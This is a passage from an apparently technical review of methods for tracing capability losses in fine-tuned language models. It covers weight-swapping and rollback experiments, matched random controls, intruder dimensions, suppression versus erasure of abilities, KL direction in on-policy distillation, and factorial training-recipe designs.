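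Matching by energy reverses this result in the Gemma pair. The MLP recovered 0.699 of the gain and the energy-matched controls recovered 0.563, so leaving out attention did less damage than leaving out a random part with the same energy. The evidence is weak, because the difference is only about 1.4 standard deviations of the ten draws. Even so, an analyst could conclude that attention is either more or less important than average, depending on how the controls are matched.

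Controls are more informative for smaller parts. Attention together with W_down, which holds about 42% of the parameters in the Qwen pair, recovered 0.841 of the gain. That is more than any of the ten random draws with the same parameter count (0.476–0.817) or the same energy (0.573–0.780). Random sets with the same number of matrices did better, averaging 1.117, but they contained more parameters on average. A part that is no different from random has a 1 in 11 chance of beating all ten draws in a set, so this is only weak evidence that the combination is special.

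The audit's results for single types of matrix in the Qwen pair show how far sufficiency and necessity can diverge:

| Matrix type | Share of gain when added alone | Share of gain when left out |
|---|---|---|
| W_down | 0.512 | 1.159 |
| W_up | 0.439 | 1.183 |
| W_gate | 0.366 | 1.146 |
| W_o | 0.183 | 1.085 |
| W_v | 0.061 | 1.110 |
| W_q | 0.012 | 1.146 |
| W_k | −0.037 | 1.098 |

Applying only the W_down update recovers about half of the gain, but leaving it out of the full update lowers the score by only two questions. The W_k update slightly lowers the score when applied alone, yet leaving it out loses seven questions. Because the other matrix types can largely make up for a missing one, rolling back one type at a time would wrongly suggest that none of them matters. The leave-one-out scores also differ by only a few questions, so their order may be noise.

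### Rolling back the abilities that got worse

MedGemma showed no overall loss on the audit's 7,325 non-medical questions, scoring 0.9 points higher than Gemma (interval −0.2 to +2.0). To study losses, the researchers selected question sources that had at least 80 questions and where the medical model's score had fallen by at least two points. Eight of the 33 sources qualified for the Gemma pair, and MedGemma answered 86 fewer of their 2,469 questions correctly than Gemma did.

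A mixed model's recovery is 1 if it does as well as the base model on these questions and 0 if it does as badly as the medical model. The table shows each mixed model's recovery and the share of the medical gain it kept.

| Decoder update | Gemma pair, gain kept | Gemma pair, losses recovered | Qwen pair, gain kept | Qwen pair, losses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 0.974 | 0.070 | 1.183 | 0.556 |
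| Attention rolled back | 0.699 | 0.279 | 0.756 | 0.387 |
| MLP rolled back | 0.359 | 0.593 | 0.293 | 0.986 |
| Whole update at half strength | 0.863 | 0.744 | 0.866 | 0.789 |

Rolling back the MLP reversed most of the selected losses in both pairs but also removed about two-thirds of the medical gain. In the Gemma pair, it removed 63% of the gain and 56% of the losses that the full decoder update produced. Rolling back attention removed 28% of the gain and 22% of the losses, so neither part accounted for a larger share of the losses than of the gain.

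Halving the whole update did better on both measures than either rollback in the Gemma pair. In the Qwen pair, it kept far more of the gain than the MLP rollback and recovered about four-fifths of the losses. A partial rollback is worth considering as a repair only if it beats simply halving the update.

The Qwen figures are also inconsistent. Rolling back attention should give the same model as transplanting the MLP, and in the Gemma pair the two experiments give identical results. In the Qwen pair, the rollback kept 0.756 of the gain, but the transplant recovered 1.024. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the Qwen rollbacks started from the complete HuatuoGPT model, including its embeddings, normalisation parameters and output head, while the transplants used the base model's.

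The rollback results depend on the starting model. The full Qwen decoder update had a recovery of 0.556, so the audited matrices reproduced less than half of the selected losses. When the rollbacks started from that mixture, the MLP rollback raised recovery to 0.986, while the attention rollback made the losses worse. When they started from HuatuoGPT, where recovery was zero, both rollbacks raised recovery.

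Choosing the losses after seeing the scores also makes them look easier to repair. The Croatian questions qualified because MedGemma got two fewer right out of 100. Serbian and economics questions also fell by exactly two points but were not listed, perhaps because of rounding error. A source's score can fall two points by chance, and chance drops tend to shrink after any change that reshuffles the model's answers. In the Gemma pair, the random parts recovered between 24% and 59% of the losses on average.

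The Gemma losses are also too small to measure recovery precisely. For the MLP transplanted at 80% strength, the audit gives a recovery of 0.628, with a 95% interval from −0.154 to 1.193. The estimate for the Qwen MLP rollback is more precise, with an interval from 0.800 to 1.234, but that interval doesn't account for how the questions were chosen.

The audit's result that no single family of matrices carries the losses is therefore credible for these two pairs, but it is weak evidence about larger losses. A 20-point drop on a task chosen in advance would be much easier to trace.

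### Weight Patching and small sets of components

The medical audit moved whole families of matrices, whereas *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) transplants single attention heads and single MLP neurons. Transplanting a neuron, meaning one hidden unit of the MLP, copies one column each of the gate and up matrices and one row of the down matrix, in the paper's notation. Transplanting an attention head copies only its slices of W_q and W_o, because newer Llama models share keys and values between several heads.

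The experiments compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B. They tested the ability to follow format instructions from IFEval, such as writing entirely in capital letters or avoiding commas.

Copying one neuron rarely changes a whole response, so they measured an internal signal instead. They ran the instruction-tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction and averaged the difference between its running sums at a chosen layer. This gives a direction associated with the instruction. They chose the layer at which adding the direction to the base model's activations best restored the behaviour. Let F be the cosine between a model's running sum at that layer and the direction. The score of a component c is then the average over prompts of

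[ F(base with c from the tuned model) − F(base) ] / [ F(tuned) − F(base) ]

A score of 0.1 means that copying this component closes a tenth of the gap between the two models.

Testing every neuron this way took about 25 hours in Llama 3.2 3B and about 20 days in the 13B model. Sun and colleagues therefore mostly ranked neurons by a first-order estimate, the dot product of each component's update with the gradient of F. The estimate took less than half a minute even for the 13B model. It agreed with the exact test on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in the 3B model but only 49% in the 13B model, so rankings of individual neurons in larger models are uncertain.

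Sun and colleagues copied activations as well as weights from the tuned model into the base model. On the capital-letters task, activation patching identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified MLP neurons in the early layers. Disabling a few of the heads badly damaged the tuned model's performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Disabling the early neurons did more damage, and restoring them recovered much more.

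They infer that early neurons hold the learned changes, middle-layer heads collect and route the resulting signal, and later neurons turn it into text. The heads seem necessary for the behaviour but not sufficient. The early neurons also seem to interact, because performance collapsed abruptly once a small set of them was removed, though no single neuron accounted for the behaviour.

Earlier, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) had similarly found that locating a fact by tracing activations gave almost no guidance on which layer to edit to change that fact.

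On the actual IFEval tasks, copying the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base model restored a substantial part of the tuned model's performance. Components selected by weight patching worked better than those selected by activation patching. The neurons were partly task-specific. Restoring the top 2,000 early neurons for one instruction usually helped most with that instruction.

To test the scores externally, Sun and colleagues used them to merge models specialised in code, mathematics and instruction following. Their method had the best average over six benchmarks for three of the four model combinations, but much of the advantage came from IFEval. When they merged the code and instruction-following models, a 13.7-point gain on IFEval accounted for about 60% of the improvement over simple averaging.

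In both the audit and the Weight Patching experiments, transplanting MLP weights restores more of an ability than transplanting attention weights, but the two test different claims. The audit shows that a family holding more than 80% of the parameters can look special because of its size. Size is a much weaker explanation in Weight Patching, where 5% of the components restore much of an ability. However, its ranking favours components with large updates, because the first-order score grows with the size of the update. A fair random comparison would therefore need to match the selected components in update energy as well as number.

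Sun and colleagues used only six IFEval instruction tasks, chosen because they could extract a reliable direction for each, so their account may not extend to abilities without such a direction. They also studied an ability that training had added. The same method could be used to study a loss by copying components from the base model into the damaged one, which would roll back the updates to those components.

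### Turning down single directions

Experiments can also divide an update by direction instead of by matrix. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the singular directions of fine-tuned weight matrices with those of the pretrained ones. In models trained with LoRA, they often found strong directions that had low cosine similarity with every pretrained direction, which they called intruder dimensions. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had one among their ten strongest directions.

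The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, an early language model, on six classification tasks and also studied released versions of Llama 2 7B trained on mathematics or code. They measured forgetting as the increase in loss on text like the model's pretraining data. Across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting. Higher learning rates could have caused both, so the correlation alone doesn't show that intruder dimensions caused the forgetting.

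They therefore changed the strength of the top intruder dimension in each matrix:

W_new = W_base + ΔW + (λ − 1)·σ·u·vᵀ

Here σ is the direction's singular value in the fine-tuned matrix, and u and v are its output and input directions. Setting λ = 1 leaves the matrix unchanged, and setting λ = 0 removes the direction. The table gives the percentage changes in forgetting and in accuracy on the fine-tuning task for some of the models.

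| Model and training data | LoRA rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.0 | −33.2 | −1.6 | −50.6 |
| RoBERTa, sentence entailment | 1 | −0.6 | −11.0 | −8.3 | −14.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 16 | −2.7 | −28.2 | −15.0 | −46.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 256 | +0.5 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −33.3 |
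| Llama 2 7B, code | 64 | +0.3 | −4.3 | −5.0 | −12.7 |

A modest reduction usually removed some of the forgetting with little loss of accuracy. At λ = 0.7, it removed 4% to 33% of the forgetting in these examples, so most of the forgetting came from other sources or from what remained of the direction. Stronger reductions could lower accuracy more. For the rank-16 mathematics model, λ = 0.3 cut forgetting by almost half but lowered accuracy by 15%.

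Shuttleworth and colleagues conclude that intruder dimensions cause forgetting. As a control, they scaled down pretrained directions with similar singular values, and forgetting increased. This shows that scaling down a strong direction doesn't always reduce forgetting. But the control damaged something the base model had learned, while scaling down the intruder dimensions weakened something fine-tuning had added. A closer control would weaken other parts of the update with the same energy, or shrink the whole update until it lost the same amount of energy.

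The intervention isn't an exact rollback either, because the singular value σ equals uᵀ(W_base + ΔW)v and so can include a contribution from the base weights. Subtracting only the update's contribution, (uᵀΔWv)·u·vᵀ, would avoid this. Palit and colleagues' experiment on forgotten facts supports the general idea. They worked on the update's own singular directions, and removing the strongest one restored most of the lost recall.

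To test for a capability loss, the researchers would also need to measure the ability itself. Loss on general text can change differently from task performance, as it did when Altaf added noise to Qwen3-0.6B.

### A protocol for two regimes

Suppose regime B has lost an ability that regime A has kept, and both have learned the new task. The base model can then serve as a third reference, but swapping parts directly between A and B tests the difference of interest. Since the base weights cancel, exchanging part S of the two updates means replacing B's weights in S with A's, or the reverse. One way to run the experiment is as follows:

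1. Choose the lost task, the newly learned task and a few unrelated tasks before running any swaps. If the lost task came to light by comparing many scores, confirm the loss on new questions.
2. Divide the whole model into parts, for example attention and MLP in the early, middle and late thirds of the layers, with the embeddings, normalisation parameters and output head as a seventh part. Swapping all seven must turn B into A exactly, which checks the code.
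3. Replace each part of B with A's version. Then replace each part of A with B's version. Measure every task on every mixed model.
4. Repeat each swap with random parts matched by parameter count, and again with random parts matched by energy. The relevant energy is that of W_A − W_B, because this is the change that the swap makes. If a part holds more than half of the weights, divide it further, or its controls will mostly contain the part itself.
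5. Train each regime with at least three seeds and repeat the swaps. Also swap parts between two runs of the same regime, which shows how much damage comes from mixing the weights of separate runs.
6. Interpolate between the two models, W_B + t·(W_A − W_B), and compare each swap with the point on this line that performs equally well on the new task.

Let M be accuracy on the lost task. The share of the loss that a swap repairs in B, and the share that it causes in A, are

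repair = [ M(B with A's part) − M(B) ] / [ M(A) − M(B) ]

harm = [ M(A) − M(A with B's part) ] / [ M(A) − M(B) ]

Repair tests whether B's version of the part is necessary for the loss, given the rest of B, while harm tests whether it is sufficient, given the rest of A. Both results need to be compared with the controls.

| Repair | Harm | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | B's part carries most of the loss |
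| High | Low | B's part does its damage together with other changes in B |
| Low | High | B's part can cause the loss, but so can other changes in B |
| Low | Low | The part is not important by itself |

Suppose A scores 70% on the lost task and B scores 50%. Giving B the late MLP matrices from A raises its score to 64%, a repair of 0.7. Giving A the late MLP matrices from B lowers its score only to 66%, a harm of 0.2. If the matched controls give about 0.25 for both, A's late MLP matrices restore much of the lost capability in B, but B's matrices cause little loss in A. The next step would be to swap the late MLP matrices together with each of the other parts, because the remaining 16 points of the drop must depend on at least one of them.

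If swapping in A's part also removes much of what B learned on the new task, the swap may be repairing the loss by undoing B's training in general. The medical audit found this when it rolled back the MLP, and in one pair, halving the whole update gave a better balance between repair and new-task performance. A swap is evidence of a specific cause if it repairs more of the loss than interpolating between A and B does at the same new-task score.

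Measuring these shares requires enough questions on the lost task. With 1,000 questions and scores of 70% and 50%, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about two points, or 0.1 of the gap. Testing the models on the same questions usually makes it smaller. If the gap were 3.5 points, as in the Gemma pair, a two-point error would be about 0.6 of the gap, and a full repair would be hard to distinguish from none.

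Swapping seven parts in two directions makes 14 tests, which increases the chance of a lucky result. With 20 random draws per test, a part that is no different from random beats all of them 1 time in 21. If the tests are independent, there is about an even chance that at least one of the 14 will do so by luck. Repeating the experiment with new seeds is the best protection, and it also shows whether the loss comes from the same part each time.

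With a single set of matched controls, this requires nearly 300 mixed models for each pair of runs. To save time, an analyst could first estimate each part's effect from the gradient of the loss on the task the model got worse at, as Sun and colleagues did for neurons, and run the full set of controls only for the most promising parts. A few parts with low estimates should also get the full set, because the estimate can miss strong interactions.

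## How can the cause of a capability loss be traced to the training recipe?

Swapping weights between two models can show that regime B's late MLP matrices account for most of its capability loss, but not why B's training changed them that way. If the two recipes differ in several ways, such as the data and the number format of the saved weights, comparing A with B can't separate the effects of those differences.

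The weights are seldom enough to identify the training recipe, because different recipes can produce similar updates. Since the random part of an Adam update grows roughly as η·√T, for a learning rate η and T steps, doubling the learning rate and training for a quarter as many steps gives an update of about the same size. Changing the loss function can also have little effect on the update's direction. Three of the losses that Nikolich and colleagues compared produced updates with cosine similarities of about 0.97.

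Separating the effects takes new training runs. These are expensive, so it makes sense to check first that B has really lost the ability.

### Is the loss real?

A benchmark program formats each question, runs the model and extracts a final answer from the response. A problem at any of these steps can lower the score of a model that still has the ability.

The formatting step uses a chat template, which adds markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, lists mismatched templates among the common failures of RL runs. If training and evaluation format the prompts differently, the reward rises while the evaluation score falls, and format errors appear only in the evaluation. Verma recommends using the same formatting code for both and checking that the templates are identical. When comparing regimes, it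 helps to test the base, A and B with every template that any of them used. If B does badly only with the base model's template, it has learned a new format and may not have lost any capability.

Answer extraction causes similar problems. Verma warns that programs often fail to extract mathematical answers written in LaTeX. A looser program that accepts any number can mistake an intermediate result for the answer, and it hides when the token limit has cut a response short. He recommends using a strict program and reporting how often it finds an answer.

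Suppose the base model scores 70% and B scores 55%, but the program extracts an answer from 95% of the base's responses and only 75% of B's. Among those responses, the base is right 73.7% of the time and B 73.3%. Nearly all of the 15-point loss could come from formatting or truncation. It could also be a real loss of capability if B rambles past the token limit on problems it can't solve, so someone has to read a sample of the failures to tell which.

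### Suppressed and erased abilities

A model can also keep an ability that it no longer uses. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about this distinction between suppressing an ability and losing it. It cites earlier studies, including *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024), in which alternative prompts brought back abilities that fine-tuning had suppressed. Its own experiments measure how long a suppressed ability survives.

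The researchers trained small transformers on an artificial language. Each sequence starts as one symbol. Rules expand each symbol into two, and after four rounds there are 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable expansions, like synonyms. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sequences that used only three of the six, so it had no new rules to learn.

At first, about half the expansions in the model's output were ones that the fine-tuning data left out, but that share soon fell almost to zero. To test whether the model could still interpret the deleted rules, the researchers used them in the context and had the model predict a next token that obeyed the kept rules. The model still predicted this token almost as well as possible, and its internal vectors for deleted and kept synonyms stayed nearly identical. The predictions and the similarity between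 the vectors deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training.

Across three learning rates η, the time to suppression was proportional to 1/η and the time to erasure to 1/η². The first matches weights drifting under Adam, where the distance covered in T steps grows as η·T, and the second matches weights wandering, where it grows as η·√T.

Luo and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The model's use of the deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but its internal vectors degraded as fast as before. A penalty that pulled the weights towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the degradation, while strong weight decay made it start earlier.

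A model trained on English and French passages behaved similarly after fine-tuning on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its representation of French sentences deteriorated only after that. If French returned to the training data before the deterioration began, the model recovered immediately. If French returned later, the model was much worse at relearning it. In larger Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers saw a similar separation between the two declines only in limited cases.

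The learning rate can therefore determine what kind of loss a regime causes. Suppose suppression takes 100 steps and erasure takes 100,000 at A's learning rate, while at ten times that rate, B needs 10 steps for suppression and 1,000 for erasure. After 2,000 steps neither model shows the ability, and a benchmark might give them the same score, but only B has erased it.

Several tests can separate the two cases. The easiest are to add worked examples to the prompt or to state the required format explicitly. Another is to retrain the model briefly on the lost task, provided that a model that never had the ability gets the same retraining for comparison. Adding new parameters is less informative, because they may supply an ability that the fine-tuned weights no longer hold. *HyperRepair* (2026), for example, recovers general abilities by running a repair pathway alongside the frozen fine-tuned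 weights.

### Changing one part of a distillation recipe

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) is about what a model fails to acquire, while most of the work above is about what a model loses. The experiment is still a good example of how to trace such a difference to the training recipe, and Tang and Yang also measured the weight updates.

In on-policy distillation, the student model generates its own text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token at each position. Tang and Yang tested whether this transfers facts, reasoning skills or both. To separate the two, they invented 25 "facts", each a random table that maps every pair of digits to another digit. A question applies one table to two four-digit numbers, position by position, so the model must recall four entries to answer. Because the entries are random, it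 can't work out one from the others.

The skill is combining such operations. In a chain, like ((a ∘ b) ∘ c) ∘ d, each step uses the previous result. In a tree, like (a ∘ b) ∘ (c ∘ d), the model has to finish one branch, work on the other and then return to the first result. The test problems had seven operations.

The students came from Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B, Gemma 2 2B and OLMo 3 7B. Tang and Yang first taught each student 20 of the tables and how to solve chains. They then trained three teachers from copies of the student, one on the other five tables, one on trees and one on both. A fourth teacher, an unchanged copy of the student, was a content-free control.

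Students of the tree teacher solved 79.1% of problems with tree structures that appeared in neither the teacher's training nor the distillation, compared with 0.7% for the control students. Students of the fact teacher answered only 13.1% of single questions about the new tables (0.03% for the control) and 0.5% of chains of such questions.

An answer counts only if all four digits are right, so the scores understate the students' factual learning. If a student knows a fraction p of the entries, spread evenly over the tables, it gets all four digits right about p⁴ of the time, so a score of 13.1% corresponds to knowing about 60% of the entries. One wrong answer that Tang and Yang print is 0135 instead of 8135.

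### Which part of the recipe blocked the facts?

Ordinary distillation differs from the on-policy kind in two ways. The student learns from the teacher's text instead of its own, and it usually minimises a different KL divergence. With P_T for the teacher's probabilities and P_S for the student's, the two versions are

forward KL = Σ_y P_T(y) · log( P_T(y) / P_S(y) )

reverse KL = Σ_y P_S(y) · log( P_S(y) / P_T(y) )

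On-policy distillation normally trains the student on its own text with reverse KL. Tang and Yang varied the text source and the KL direction independently on Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 2B, keeping the starting student, data and optimizer settings the same. When the students learned from their own text, switching from reverse to forward KL raised accuracy on the new facts from 11.0% to 54.1% for Qwen and from 33.0% to 94.1% for Gemma. With forward KL, switching to the teacher's text made almost no difference (54.1% for Qwen and 93.0% for Gemma). The KL direction therefore caused most of the failure to learn facts.

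Their explanation is that reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so it hardly penalises the student for neglecting a token that it thinks unlikely. The gradients show how this works. The push on the score of the correct token y is

forward: P_T(y) − P_S(y)

reverse: P_S(y) · ( KL − log( P_S(y) / P_T(y) ) )

Suppose the teacher is almost certain of the right digit. The student gives that digit a probability of 0.001 and is almost certain of a wrong digit, to which the teacher gives a probability of one in a million. The forward push is then about 1 and the reverse push about 0.02.

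This requires the students to be confidently wrong, and the results suggest that they were. A student that guessed at random among the ten digits for one missing entry would have a 97% chance of getting it right at least once in 32 attempts. But allowing 32 attempts raised the students' average score on new facts only from 13.1% to 15.7%.

Tang and Yang also conclude that learning from the student's own text drives the transfer of skill. Their evidence is the number of bits needed to encode correct solutions to unseen trees, which is lower when the student finds these solutions more probable:

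| Model and training text | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, teacher's text | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| Qwen3-4B, student's own text | 1.77 | 1.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B, teacher's text | 28.13 | 17.40 |
| Gemma 2 2B, student's own text | 25.65 | 13.65 |

Because the design crosses the two factors, each effect can be averaged over the other. On Qwen, using the student's text saved 0.8 bits and forward KL saved 0.4. On Gemma, the student's text saved 3.1 bits and forward KL saved 11.4. The student's text helped in every comparison, but on Gemma the KL direction mattered much more. This measure favours forward KL, because forward KL trains the student to give the teacher's tokens a high probability. On the unseen trees, the two Qwen students that learned from their own text had nearly equal accuracy, 76.8% with reverse KL and 76.4% with forward KL.

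The experiments also tested Qwen3-4B on natural questions. A teacher that had learned 809 facts from 2026 scored 84.6% on them, but its student's score fell slightly, from 11.3% to 9.6%. A mathematics teacher raised its student's score on 201 competition problems from 17.4% to 23.9%, or 13 more problems. The fact teacher's student also solved four more of these problems, so the gain in mathematics is modest compared with the noise. These runs used only reverse KL, so they show the same pattern but don't test its cause.

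### What the distillation weights would have suggested

Tang and Yang trained all the students with rank-16 LoRA adapters and measured the merged updates. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. Effective rank here is the exponential of the entropy of the energy shares, and it can't exceed 16. The last column shows accuracy on new facts for the fact teacher and on unseen trees for the tree teacher.

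| Teacher | Text and KL | Update norm | Effective rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Student's, reverse | 2.01 | 2.4 | 11% |
| Facts | Student's, forward | 2.64 | 2.5 | 54% |
| Facts | Teacher's, forward | 2.86 | 2.5 | 54% |
| Trees | Student's, reverse | 1.27 | 3.3 | 77% |
| Trees | Student's, forward | 1.55 | 2.7 | 76% |
| Control, fact prompts | Student's, reverse | 0.30 | 10.2 | 0.03% (four-model mean) |

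An analyst who had only the norms and effective ranks would correctly conclude that the control student had learned little, because its update has about 2% of the energy of the smallest fact update, spread over many more directions. The analyst might also conclude that the fact teacher taught its students more than the tree teacher did, which is wrong for the standard recipe. The student that learned 11% of the facts has an update norm 1.6 times that of the student that learned to solve 77% of the trees. The effective ranks also don't show that one fact student scored five times as high as another.

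The layer profiles are more striking. The table gives the average norm per layer in each quarter of Qwen3-4B, with ranges across the four combinations of text and KL.

| Layers | Fact teacher | Tree teacher | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 0.24–0.33 | 0.25–0.29 | 0.04–0.05 |
| 9–17 | 0.25–0.39 | 0.26–0.27 | 0.05 |
| 18–26 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.18–0.25 | 0.05 |
| 27–35 | 0.46–0.65 | 0.11–0.24 | 0.06 |

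Tang and Yang infer that facts are concentrated in the final layers and that learning the skill changes earlier layers that route information. But the fact updates were largest in the last quarter of the layers whether or not the student had learned many facts. The runs also used different prompts, chains for one teacher and trees for the other, so the prompts could explain the layer profile. The appendix lists layer 34 as a peak for tree updates too, with layers 3 and 11, but the main table omits it. Restoring the final layers of a forward-KL student to their starting values would test whether they hold the facts.

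The MLP matrices held 78% of the energy in the fact update from training on the teacher's text with forward KL. They contain about 74% of the weights in those layers, so the 78% share is weak evidence that facts go into the MLP.

The cosines between fact and tree updates were 0.004–0.018 for Qwen and at most 0.046 across the three models measured. Tang and Yang describe the updates as occupying nearly orthogonal subspaces. All the runs used one training seed, which normally makes updates more alike, so the low cosines suggest that the two kinds of training moved the weights in different directions. They don't show whether the difference came from the abilities or the prompts.

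Changing only the KL direction gave cosines of 0.50–0.53 between Qwen's fact updates and 0.73–0.78 between its tree updates. By the law of cosines, the two fact students that learned from their own text ended up 2.3 apart and the two tree students 1.1 apart. An analyst might correctly guess from this that the KL direction matters more for facts, but couldn't tell from the cosine which of the two students knows the facts.

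The study also has a small confound in its learning rates. The embeddings of the new table names moved 0.042 in the fact teacher, which knew all the facts, and at most 0.007 in the distilled students. This is weak evidence that facts depend on changes to the embeddings, because the teacher trained with a learning rate 33 times as high and its embeddings for the old tables moved even further, 0.063.

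### LoRA, full fine-tuning and a lost thinking mode

In a case closer to the usual problem, Verma trained models on mathematics with RL and then tested them on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The models were tested in thinking mode, where they write out long reasoning before answering.

| Model | Training | Steps | AIME score, thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|
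| Qwen3-14B | None | – | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | RL, all weights, bf16 | 200 | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | RL, all weights, 8-bit format | 200 | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | RL, LoRA on a 4-bit base | 100 | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Distillation | 200 | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | None | – | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | RL, LoRA on a 4-bit base | 100 | 52.5% |

Verma also subtracted the weights. He reports that LoRA moved them about seven times less than full fine-tuning and did not touch the embeddings or the output head:

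| Part of the model | 32B LoRA, step 100 | 14B full fine-tuning, step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 0.0145% | 0.101% |
| MLP | 0.0146% | 0.106% |
| Attention | 0.0168% | 0.114% |
| Output head | 0 | 0.046% |
| Embeddings | 0 | 0.026% |

(Verma's figures for the whole model are 100 times smaller than these, apparently because of a stray percent sign. A pooled ratio can't be so far below the ratios for the MLP and attention, which hold most of the weights.)

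He argues that thinking mode depends on the embeddings and output head, so full fine-tuning damaged it by changing them, while LoRA preserved it because LoRA couldn't change them. This could be true, but the weight measurements are weak evidence for it.

The factor of seven comes from comparing two runs that differ in model size, number of steps, precision and the set of trainable weights. Doubling the steps alone would move the weights about 1.4 to 2 times as far. The 14B LoRA run, which kept its thinking-mode score, is more relevant, but the weight comparison doesn't include it.

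In the fully fine-tuned model, the embeddings and output head moved less, relative to their size, than the MLP and attention weights. Full fine-tuning also moved the MLP and attention weights much further than LoRA did, so they are at least as plausible a cause of the loss. The 8-bit run further weakens the argument because it also trained all the weights but lost 11 points, compared with 24 for the bf16 run. Noise could explain part of that gap, since the 8-bit score averages only two evaluations.

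Fine-tuning may also have suppressed the ability rather than removed it. Without thinking mode and with greedy decoding, the fully fine-tuned bf16 model scored 20% on AIME, up from 10% for the base model. In thinking mode it scored 22%. A model that had stopped reasoning at length would score about the same in both modes, as this one did. Measuring the length of its reasoning and how often it hit the token limit would help check this, as would starting its answers with a few lines of the base model's reasoning.

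Verma acknowledges that the comparison is not a controlled test of one factor. He suggests testing whether particular weights matter by selecting the top 5%, 10% or 30% of weights by how far they moved. Later in the book he proposes a related test on "fork tokens", the points in a response where the model's attempts diverge. He ran neither test, so the link between thinking mode and the embeddings and output head is a hypothesis.

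A simpler and better check than the top-k% test would be to roll back the embeddings and head of the damaged model, see whether its thinking-mode score returns to about 46%, and then transplant only the embedding and head changes into the base model. If the embeddings and head moved less than other weights, the most-moved weights that the top-k% test selects might include few of theirs.

### A factorial experiment on the recipe

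Even a successful restoration wouldn't show whether the same thing would happen with a lower learning rate or fewer steps. That takes a factorial experiment, which trains a model with every combination of the factors under test. For Verma's case, the smallest useful version has four recipes:

| Recipe | Inner layers | Embeddings and head | If only the embeddings and head matter | If only full training of the inner layers matters |
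|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All weights | Trained | Loss | Loss |
| 2 | All weights | Frozen | No loss | Loss |
| 3 | LoRA | Frozen | No loss | No loss |
| 4 | LoRA | Trained | Loss | No loss |

All four would start from the same 14B model and share the data, reward, prompt template, precision and number of steps. If M₁ to M₄ are the thinking-mode scores, the average effect of training the embeddings and head is

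½ · [ (M₁ − M₂) + (M₄ − M₃) ]

and the interaction is

(M₁ − M₂) − (M₄ − M₃)

A large interaction would mean that the damage from changing the embeddings and head depends on how the inner layers change. For example, if only recipe 1 loses the ability, the loss requires both the change to the embeddings and head and the way recipe 1 changes the inner layers. Comparing recipes 1 and 3, as Verma roughly did, can't distinguish any of these outcomes.

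Shenfeld and colleagues used the same kind of design to find out why RL forgets less than SFT. RL trains on the model's own outputs and pushes the model away from wrong answers. They compared methods with each combination of these two features and found that models trained on their own outputs kept more of their earlier abilities, whether or not they were also pushed away from wrong answers.

*Retaining by Doing* changed one ingredient of RL or SFT at a time. Removing GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from the starting model's outputs had little effect on its low forgetting, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. For SFT, having the model generate new training data at the start of each epoch reduced forgetting substantially, but having the initial model generate the data only once was not enough.

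### What to hold equal

The learning rate needs special care because two methods rarely work best at the same one. In *Retaining by Doing*, SFT forgot less at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ than at 10⁻⁴, but it learned the new task less well, even with ten epochs instead of two. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* reports that well-tuned SFT can learn the new task well and also forget less. The papers may disagree because they tried different settings, so a comparison with one learning rate per method can't resolve the disagreement.

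Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models per method with different settings. They plotted performance on the new task against performance on the old ones and compared the best trade-off each method achieved. To compare two regimes A and B on a smaller scale, one can train each at three or four learning rates and compare the runs that do equally well on the new task.

Matching the update norms tests whether LoRA and full fine-tuning differ in forgetting for reasons other than the size of their updates. If they still differ when the norms match, the direction or location of the update must matter. But the norm is itself a result of the recipe, so if LoRA preserves an ability because it moves the weights less, matching the norms will remove the effect under study. The difference is therefore best reported both with the ordinary recipes and with matched norms. If it disappears only when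 the norms match, the size of the update probably explains it.

Researchers can match the norms by lowering the learning rate of the training regime that moves the weights further, or by scaling its update down after training. Scaling keeps the update's direction but also removes some of what the model learned, so they need to report the new-task score with the result.

### Seeds and the number of runs

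Each recipe needs to be trained with several seeds as well as evaluated repeatedly. Most of Verma's AIME averages cover three or four seeds per checkpoint, but these seem to be repeated evaluations of one trained model. If so, they measure the randomness in its answers but not how much a second training run would differ.

In a single evaluation, a 32B model trained in bf16 beat the version trained in 4-bit format by 6.7 points in thinking mode. Over four evaluations it was 2.5 points behind, and Verma retracted his claim that it was better. He notes that with 30 questions, a single score has a 95% interval of about 18 points either way. Using more problems would reduce this uncertainty more than repeating the evaluation on the same 30.

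If recipes A and B differ in six ways, testing every combination takes 2⁶ = 64 recipes, or 192 runs with three seeds each. A smaller first experiment is to replace one ingredient of A at a time with B's, then do the reverse from B. Including the two original recipes, this takes 14 recipes and 42 runs.

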